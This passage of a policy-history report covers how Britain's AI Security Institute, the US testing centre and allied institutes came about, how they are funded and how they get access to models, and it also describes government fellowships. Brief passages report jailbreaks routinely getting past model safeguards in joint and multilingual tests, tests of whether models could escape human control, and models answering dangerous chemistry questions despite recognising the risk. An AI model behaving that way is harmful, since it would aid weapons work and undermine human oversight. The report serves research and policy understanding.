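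It is much harder to show that the stricter bills would have passed if companies had never written any policies. Industry groups lobbied hard against both bills, and they would have had at least as much reason to do so if no company had accepted any of the duties. The laws also go beyond earlier company practice in some ways, which shows that legislators can sometimes require more than companies already do voluntarily. Developers did not routinely report safety incidents to a state government, and Illinois has required audits that were not standard anywhere. The EU code largely avoids the commenter's mistake because it requires the developer to determine that the risk is acceptable before proceeding.

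The company policies probably made modest laws easier to pass and were probably not the main obstacle to strong ones. Researchers deserve considerable credit for the content of those laws, since the frameworks that companies now have to publish follow a design from 2023, but less credit for their passage. SB 53 had organised sponsors, including the campaign group Encode, and a senator, Scott Wiener, who tried again after the veto of SB 1047. Jason Green-Lowe says the field neglects this kind of work, and without it the frameworks might well have remained voluntary in the United States.

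SB 53 also discourages companies from making strict promises in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them, while vague promises carry little risk. The law lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for that change for about a year and gives other reasons for it, so the law probably wasn't the cause.

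Karnofsky thinks regulators might take Anthropic's retreat as a sign that industry-wide recommendations are empty if the company making them won't follow them alone. Or they might conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation, and that requirements to publish information aren't enough. He believes both readings are mostly true. The second is an argument for the duty that New York removed, and Karnofsky helped to invent the voluntary version of that duty.

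## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

Under most of the policies and laws in the last two sections, a company decides whether its own model is dangerous. In 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which could check those judgments. It was the first government body in the world whose job was to test frontier models, and it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced less than eight months earlier.

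Defenders of strategy research can cite a 2021 paper that asked governments for something similar to the taskforce. But ministers first wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and use AI, and only later made it a safety project. Its history therefore has to explain both why they set it up and why they changed its purpose.

### From public services to dangerous models

In March 2023 the government published an update to its foreign and defence policy, the Integrated Review Refresh, which included a plan for a taskforce on foundation models. These are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. On 24 April ministers gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million.

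The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes plans to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first trials due within six months. Ministers hoped for quicker diagnoses in hospitals, more free time for teachers and higher productivity, and wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capabilities. They also wanted the country to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", by which they seem to have meant mainly that AI should be reliable enough for people to trust and use. The press release doesn't mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

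The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Ministers announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the Bletchley summit. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

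On 7 September the government changed the name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Its account of its work did not mention the trials in public services.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, made the taskforce permanent on 2 November, the last day of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the risks that the institute would look for, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the taskforce's other two jobs stayed in the technology department. These were finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI industry and skills, which had been the taskforce's main purpose in April.

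### An outside chair with access to the prime minister

Ministers said they had modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In 2020 the government put a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, in charge of that taskforce. She reported directly to the prime minister, and her team ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

The AI taskforce copied the most visible parts of this arrangement. Hogarth also came from venture capital, and he reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government promised him the same "delegated authority" so he could make decisions quickly. Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who directed the team, came from Sunak's private office and had run a Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

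Hogarth was an investor with money in the industry he would be examining, so he agreed to conditions that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

The Taskforce hired quickly. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth reported that his researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. He didn't say how many researchers there were, so there could have been about 17 with as little experience as Rajkumar, or about five with a decade each.

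There is less evidence of fast spending. The taskforce had to follow the same Treasury rules as the rest of the department, and the department's most senior civil servant was accountable for its spending. The prime minister's interest and the date of the summit probably contributed more to the taskforce's speed than any special freedom to spend.

### Who had proposed it in writing

Three texts come up as possible sources for the institute. Only one of them came out before the government announced the taskforce.

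| Date | Writing and outside events | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Whittlestone and Clark's paper | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Plan for a taskforce |
| April 2023 | Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times | £100 million for the taskforce |
| May 2023 | Three company chiefs meet Sunak | |
| June 2023 | The Blair Institute's proposal | Hogarth becomes chair, with safety research as a key focus |
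| September 2023 | | New name: Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | | Permanent AI Safety Institute |

In an early paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that technology moves too fast for ordinary policymaking, so governments should invest in their own capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. The paper was more a case for a new kind of government work than a design for an institute, but the AI Safety Institute does much of what they recommended.

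Officials could have read the paper in time, but there is little other evidence that it influenced them. At the institute's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that managing AI's risks required "government capacity to measure and monitor" models. This is very close to the paper's wording, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which suggests that the paper's argument had become the company's position. It is weak evidence of the paper's influence on ministers, because Amodei was welcoming a decision they had already made.

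Clark himself doesn't seem to have expected governments to do the job well. When explaining how much the institute had impressed him, he said that two years earlier the idea of a government body testing models before release would have sounded "highly likely to go extraordinarily wrong" (quoted in Ritchie et al.).

Hogarth's essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, appeared on 13 April 2023, a month after the government first announced the taskforce and 11 days before it announced the money. The essay may help explain why ministers chose Hogarth to lead the taskforce, but it can't explain why they created it, and the April press release shows no sign of the essay's influence. Hogarth had written, "We are not powerless to slow down this race," and in March he had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. By June, ministers were willing to give the taskforce to someone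 who had publicly asked for AI development to slow down. That is some evidence that public advocacy worked, though most people wouldn't call an investor's newspaper essay strategy research.

In June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a state laboratory to research and test safe AI. The taskforce already had its funding and got its chair that month. The proposal might have encouraged ministers to make the taskforce permanent in November, but no document links the two.

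If Whittlestone and Clark's paper counts as the first public statement of the idea, about 22 months passed before ministers gave the taskforce its safety brief, and just over two years before they set up the permanent institute. No law has yet given the institute any powers of its own.

### ChatGPT, the company chiefs and Matt Clifford

ChatGPT is the most likely reason the government created the taskforce. It came out a few months before the March announcement, and ministers named it in April as an example of what the taskforce would work on. GPT-4 is a less likely reason. OpenAI released it on 14 March, the day after the Integrated Review Refresh came out, so it could have influenced the plan only if officials knew about it in advance.

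In the same month, the government published a policy paper on AI regulation and called specific rules for foundation models "premature" in it. The paper focused mainly on economic growth and Britain's place in the world. This focus fits the taskforce's first brief and suggests that research on catastrophic risk had little to do with the decision to create it.

Something else must explain the turn to safety, which happened between 24 April and 18 June. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about its dangers. At the end of May, Hinton and the three company chiefs signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

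The meeting with the chiefs fits the timing better than any paper does. The taskforce also needed their permission to test unreleased models. But research could still have been a cause. Staff from all three companies had helped write "Model evaluation for extreme risks", the detailed proposal for dangerous-capability evaluations published that month. The companies may have passed on the same ideas, but there is no public record of whether they did.

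Sunak's ambitions help explain why this happened in Britain. He said he wanted the country to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain couldn't match American or Chinese spending on building models, but £100 million was a large sum for testing them, and far more than the United States or the EU gave their equivalent bodies. Sunak had wanted Britain to have a role in AI for economic reasons, and he could still pursue that goal by focusing on safety.

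Matt Clifford probably had the most influence on the taskforce's design. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired the government's agency for ambitious research. In April 2023 the government announced that he would advise on the taskforce's development until it had a chair. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) credits him with helping to design it that spring. Clifford goes further on his own website, writing that he "led the design work". All three accounts are consistent with him having chosen the taskforce's structure, but they don't show that the idea for a taskforce was his. That idea was public before the first dated evidence of his involvement.

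After the summit, Clifford explained the reasoning to MPs. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records his view that the models due in 2024 would cost between ten and a hundred times as much as GPT-4, and that nobody, including their makers, could say beforehand what they would be able to do. He also gave two reasons why companies couldn't do all the testing:

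- They don't have the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that the security services have, so they can't test properly for the worst threats.
- OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had little competition. With more rivals, each month of testing would cost a company more, and it would be tempted to release sooner.

For years, strategy researchers had made similar arguments about unpredictable abilities and competitive pressure. This may be what Carol Weiss called enlightenment, in which officials absorb an idea without remembering where it came from. But Clifford knew the company chiefs well, and may instead have worked out the arguments from what they told him.

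The best documented way that research reached the government was through Rajkumar. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had personally recruited him, and Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on frontier AI safety. Hogarth may have exaggerated, since he was praising a colleague in a report meant to attract recruits. But Rajkumar could have influenced the change in the taskforce's brief, because he arrived in April, just before that change, though too late to affect the decision to create the taskforce.

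If nobody had studied catastrophic risks from AI, Britain would probably still have set up a taskforce in 2023, but would have spent the £100 million on computers and public services. It is much harder to imagine the taskforce turning to testing if nobody had already worked out what to test for. But many of the people who worked that out did technical research rather than strategy research, and the final push seems to have come from company heads and a prime minister looking for a role.

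### The people who built the tests

Researchers' influence became much easier to see once the taskforce existed. Two of the seven members of its first advisory board were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano's organisation had tested GPT-4. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The other two were Clifford and a senior doctor.

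Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director while keeping his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Other early staff had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, and the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The taskforce also borrowed expertise from outside organisations.

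| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessing risks just beyond the abilities of current models |
| Trail of Bits, a security company | Risks where AI and cybersecurity meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Two founders on loan, to develop tests of social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | Links with the wider scientific community |
| RAND and Redwood Research | Further help with the programme |

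One of the RAND researchers was Jeff Alstott, whose organisation was also advising the White House. The governments that moved first on frontier AI were therefore taking advice from some of the same people, which makes it less impressive that they reached similar conclusions.

Most of these people were technical researchers. The clearest exception is Jade Leung, who had co-written the 2021 review "AI Policy Levers" and then worked at OpenAI. In October 2023 she took a large pay cut to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024). Her main task was to design and oversee tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The institute was also developing more speculative tests of whether a model could escape human control.

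Leung later became the prime minister's adviser on AI as well. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The government's account therefore supports giving a former strategy researcher considerable credit for what the institute became, though not for its existence.

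Clifford told MPs that governments should be able to test a model in every form the public will get. If a company plans to offer a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot. But some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Someone could use this to teach a model about dangerous biology, so testers need to be able to fine-tune it too. If a company plans to let anyone download the model, testers need the whole model.

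The testers also have to protect their questions, because a question about a weapon can reveal something that only the security services know. Clifford said the companies had therefore agreed not to use the institute's questions in any future version of a model.

At the summit, nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next generation of models before release. By September 2024 the institute had completed two tests with early access, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two tests in ten months is low given how often the companies released new models, but the institute spent much of that time hiring staff and building the tests.

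The institute has since become much more productive, as its tests of Claude Mythos Preview show. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that the institute's pre-release work has identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and that other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free software for running tests.

### More money and a narrower name

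The Labour government kept the institute after the 2024 election. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious security threats, including crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This probably changed the testing less than the new name suggests, because by 2024 Leung's team was already working mainly on the risks of cyber, biological and chemical attacks and of loss of control.

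The institute's funding kept growing under both parties.

| Date | Money | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | An initial £100 million, including for public services | |
| June 2023 | | One frontier AI researcher in the department |
| September 2023 | | Over 50 years of combined experience |
| November 2023 | A promise to invest for the rest of the decade | |
| 2025 | £240 million | |
| September 2026 | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff |
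| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | |

The figures for 2025 and September 2026 come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. The £240 million would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it was probably a multi-year settlement, which would mean the two rows overlap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, enough for nearly two more years at the same rate. The same package included £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, which is close to the 2023 taskforce's original purpose.

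### Access by permission

The institute is a research organisation within the technology department and tests models under voluntary agreements. Although it is well funded, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute disclosed that Anthropic was not letting any organisation outside the United States use its Mythos 5.1 model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying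 on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A 17-day delay could use up much of the time between a model's completion and release. The episode also showed that an agreement with a company depends on that company's relations with its own government. When Sunak's team negotiated access in 2023, the main worry was whether companies would cooperate.

A British law would solve part of the problem. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. But Parliament would have much less power over models that American companies used only internally, released only in the United States, or were forbidden by the US government to share.

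The government has not proposed such a law. In October it published plans to strengthen protection against AI threats, and Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

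Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on testing models before release. They want it to help British companies that check AI systems for customers. It would set standards that the national accreditation body could use to certify these companies. It could also study how to trace the actions of AI agents. This work would make the institute useful even if it lost early access to models again. But the certified companies would also need permission to examine American models, so they would face the same access problem with the most dangerous systems.

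The institute still has direct access to the prime minister, an arrangement Hogarth's taskforce copied from the Vaccine Taskforce. In late November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it.

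Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and repeated its conclusion to a committee of MPs. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

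It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. A cyberattack had shut down services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham thought AI had helped the attackers. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, one commentator argues that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The attack explains his urgency, but the letter better explains his concern about AI systems that improve themselves, a concern with no obvious connection to the attack. One of his proposed international principles was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For the time being, he asked the companies to be open and offered them the institute's help.

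## Safety institutes in the United States and elsewhere

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would have an AI safety institute too. Over the next 13 months, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea also set up institutes. These governments copied the British name and the idea of a public body that studies advanced AI. The United States didn't match Britain's funding, and by late 2026 its institute had changed its name twice and stopped publishing its research.

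### A home in a standards agency

Raimondo put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST doesn't regulate companies, and they use its AI guidance voluntarily. The British taskforce had started as a new team with access to the prime minister, whereas the American institute was a small part of an old agency, several levels below the president.

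The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) wanted the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study new risks. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy.

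In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like Britain's. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that known jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards they tested.

### What each new name changed

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a September 2026 order for agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence". After that order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

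The official lists of duties allow a direct comparison.

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | For known and emerging risks | For "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Unchanged |
| Standards | Develop them for safety, security and testing | Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Unchanged |
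| Discrimination, privacy and authenticating content | Included | Not listed | Not listed |
| Rival countries' models | Not listed | Assess their abilities and look for hidden backdoors | Unchanged |
| Other governments | Coordinate with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Unchanged |

The second renaming did little more than replace "AI" with "SI" in the list, as the current version in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The first ended the centre's work on discrimination and privacy, and its focus on "demonstrable" risks leaves less room for dangers that nobody has yet fully seen, such as humans losing control of AI. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities.

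The centre also continued to test models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed testing agreements with the centre. Developers often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

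In February 2025 the institute began a project with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The project continued under all three of the institute's names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions published in October 2026. The answers could help with either legitimate work or a weapon. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Most models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

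Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the 2021 paper calling for governments to monitor AI, offers a good explanation of why testing survived. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues that a government that cares little about AI safety can still want to know what AI can do, because the knowledge helps with innovation and national security. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in early 2025, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." A few months later, the administration gave the centre the extra job of assessing Chinese models.

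### Tests that nobody has to act on

In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 26 June Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of the ban (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban may have started after that or may not have covered Chinese models.

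The ban came a year after the first renaming and about three months before the order that led to the second. Neither renaming caused it, and a centre that had kept "safety" in its name could have lost its right to publish just as easily.

In April the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has since run the centre on an acting basis.

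The centre's tests also seemed to have little influence on officials' decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre had apparently tested one of them days before the model went offline, but that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Trump's June order on cyber abilities left the choice of models to the National Security Agency rather than the centre.

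Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American one. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since the American centre also works in classified settings and may report its findings privately. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long wanted governments to be able to do this kind of testing.

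In November two former officials told reporters that the centre's staff now answered informally to a White House office. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre is short of money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. The two ratios are compatible. Congress gave the centre $10 million for 2026, and a two-year loan from a government technology fund adds about $5 million. The British institute spends about £66 million a year, or $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is 8.6 times the centre's budget without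 the loan and 5.7 times its budget with it.

IFP, the think tank that published *The H20 Problem*, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's basic budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. That would be $2 million more than IFP's minimal version requires.

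A House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish and allow it up to $20 million. But the centre's work would stay mostly the same, and companies could still refuse to hand over a model.

### The international network

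At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and that November the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) had described it as a network of safety institutes "and other government-backed scientific offices", a definition that could include governments that had no institute yet.

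Singapore led one of the network's joint tests of whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Every member except the United States took part. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and gave them to two models that anyone can download. The prompts asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, for private information and for copyrighted material, and some used jailbreaks. A language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

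The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automatic grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders. The second finding was probably more useful to the institutes, which rely on automatic grading because people can't read thousands of answers for every new model. A grader that misjudges answers in Telugu could make a model look safer than it is. The test is a good example of what the network can add, because no single institute could easily have staffed it.

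In December 2025, the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The AI Security Institute says the network now focuses on the science of evaluations. Britain's technology department presented this as a way to build trust in AI, quoting a minister who called trust "the foundation of progress" (DSIT, 2025). NIST wrote of reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

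The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science changed its name more than its purpose. It had worked on testing methods from the start, and its main product in 2026 was a guide to automatic grading, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The new name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, and the American centre hosted the December meeting. But the members have agreed only on better ways to measure a model, not on what any of them should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

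### Who can demand a model

Most of the bodies in the network rely on cooperation from companies. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception.

| Body | Set up | Home | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | Technology department | Voluntary agreements |
| US institute | November 2023 | NIST | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Can demand information and access to models; the Commission can impose fines |
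| Japan's institute | February 2024 | Government agency for information technology | None; publishes guidance |
| Singapore's institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None; does research and testing |
| Canada's institute | November 2024 | Industry department | None; funds and does research |
| South Korea's institute | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | None; does research and testing |

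Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that had opened two years earlier, its AI safety institute. Using an existing centre let Singapore lead international tests quickly, but companies could refuse the centre's requests without penalty.

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint experts to test it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the $1 million penalty in California's law.

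A company may be more open with testers who cannot punish it, which is an advantage of the British arrangement. But when Britain lost access for 17 days in September 2026, the AI Office would have been in a stronger position in its place, at least if the model was already on sale in Europe.

### Did research or diplomacy spread the institutes?

The dates suggest that diplomacy led countries to found institutes, through invitations to meetings where other governments already had them. Singapore named its institute during the week of the Seoul summit. Canada launched its institute eight days before the network first met, and South Korea, which had co-hosted the summit in May, launched its own a week after the meeting. Australia joined the network a year before it announced an institute. Neither South Korea nor Singapore had a research community comparable to the one around GovAI and CSET, so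 a country evidently didn't need its own strategy researchers to want an institute.

The AI Office originated separately from Britain's institute. The European Parliament asked for such an office in June 2023, while amending the AI Act and before Britain's institute existed.

American officials mostly attributed the institute to their own government's work. At its first workshop, NIST (2023) credited its existing framework for managing AI risks and Biden's executive order, which had given NIST new duties on testing. The Commerce Department had also named the British institute as a partner the day it announced the American one. The officials' explanation is plausible, since NIST would probably have tested frontier models in some form even if Britain had never held a summit, although perhaps later and without a separate institute.

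Research still had some indirect influence. RAND's staff had sent ideas to the people drafting the executive order, and the countries that copied Britain's institute were copying something researchers had helped to build. But because these countries copied each other, the number of institutes is poor evidence of how persuasive the research was. Seven governments may have similar institutes because one argument succeeded in London and several rounds of diplomacy then spread the idea.

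Researchers influenced the work inside the American institute more directly. In April 2024 Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, who had helped design responsible scaling policies, as its head of AI safety. He still held the post in mid-2026, after a change of president, the renaming of the institute and the removal of a director who had come from Anthropic.

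## Fellowships that place researchers in government

Few AI experts are well known enough for a cabinet member to offer them a job, as the commerce secretary did with Paul Christiano. Most would have to go through a slow hiring process to get a government job that pays much less than a company would. Policy fellowships make it easier to move into government. Typically, a nonprofit selects experts, teaches them how government works, helps them find an office and pays their salaries for a year or two.

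Fellowships can move people from writing about policy to working on it, so they are relevant to the charge that research takes the place of action. Jason Green-Lowe's headcount includes few of these people.

### From application to office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the best-known fellowship for AI policy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications for its 2027 cohort, and the call describes each step of the process.

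Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, give references and complete a short paid work test. They need to know their subject but don't need policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors, so only some are strategy researchers.

From January to March, successful applicants train part-time from home. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they look for a host in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Fellows choose which organisations to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews.

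Full-time work usually starts in the summer. It lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for the others, who may get a second term. Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The standard salary for the previous cohort was $113,000, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org.

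In July 2026 Horizon also advertised a faster programme for people with relevant experience who could start work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. The senior salary is well above the top of the government's general pay scale, so few agencies could match it with their own money.

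The host supervises and directs all of a fellow's work. In a Senate office, a fellow can recommend a policy, but the senator decides whether to adopt it. Fellows in Congress can do much of the work of an ordinary policy aide. Ethan Keeler, an engineer who spent 2019 in Senator Maria Cantwell's office on another fellowship, contributed text for bills, wrote memos and speeches, met interest groups and accompanied the senator to hearings.

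### What the success rates count

TechCongress is older than Horizon and places its fellows only in Congress. Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, founded it in 2015 to bring in people with technical skills.

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Congress, executive branch and think tanks | Congress |
| Total placed | More than 80 by January 2026 | 140 by February 2026 |
| Largest funder | At least 39% of recorded grants, 2022–2024 | No more than 20% of the budget, by its own rule |
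| Later careers | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs | Over two-thirds in the public sector |

The figures on fellows' later careers come from the programmes themselves and aren't comparable, because Horizon counts jobs in "policy and government", which can include jobs at think tanks, while TechCongress counts public-sector jobs. Counting only full-time congressional staff gives a lower figure. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27 percent, had taken such jobs.

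The number of placements depends on the definition. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022. In another with the same closing date, *Program Director (Talent)*, it counted more than 100 experts who had come through the fellowship. The larger figure may include people Horizon had selected but not yet placed. Both totals include fellows at think tanks such as RAND as well as those in government offices.

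Outsiders have checked only part of this. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when Horizon had placed about 50 people, draws on interviews with fellows and others in Washington. The interviewees confirmed that Horizon was good at finding strong placements, and every fellow interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them, still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

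The best available breakdown of Horizon's congressional placements by party is in a critical Washington Examiner article from late 2025, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It counts nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and mentions placements at the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* names all 15 fellows of 2026 and describes their work. Five went to senators, five to members of the House of Representatives and five to House committees. Eight worked for Democrats and six for Republicans, and the list doesn't give a party for the fellow at the House Appropriations Committee. Nine had AI in their portfolios, and two of the 15 worked on semiconductor policy.

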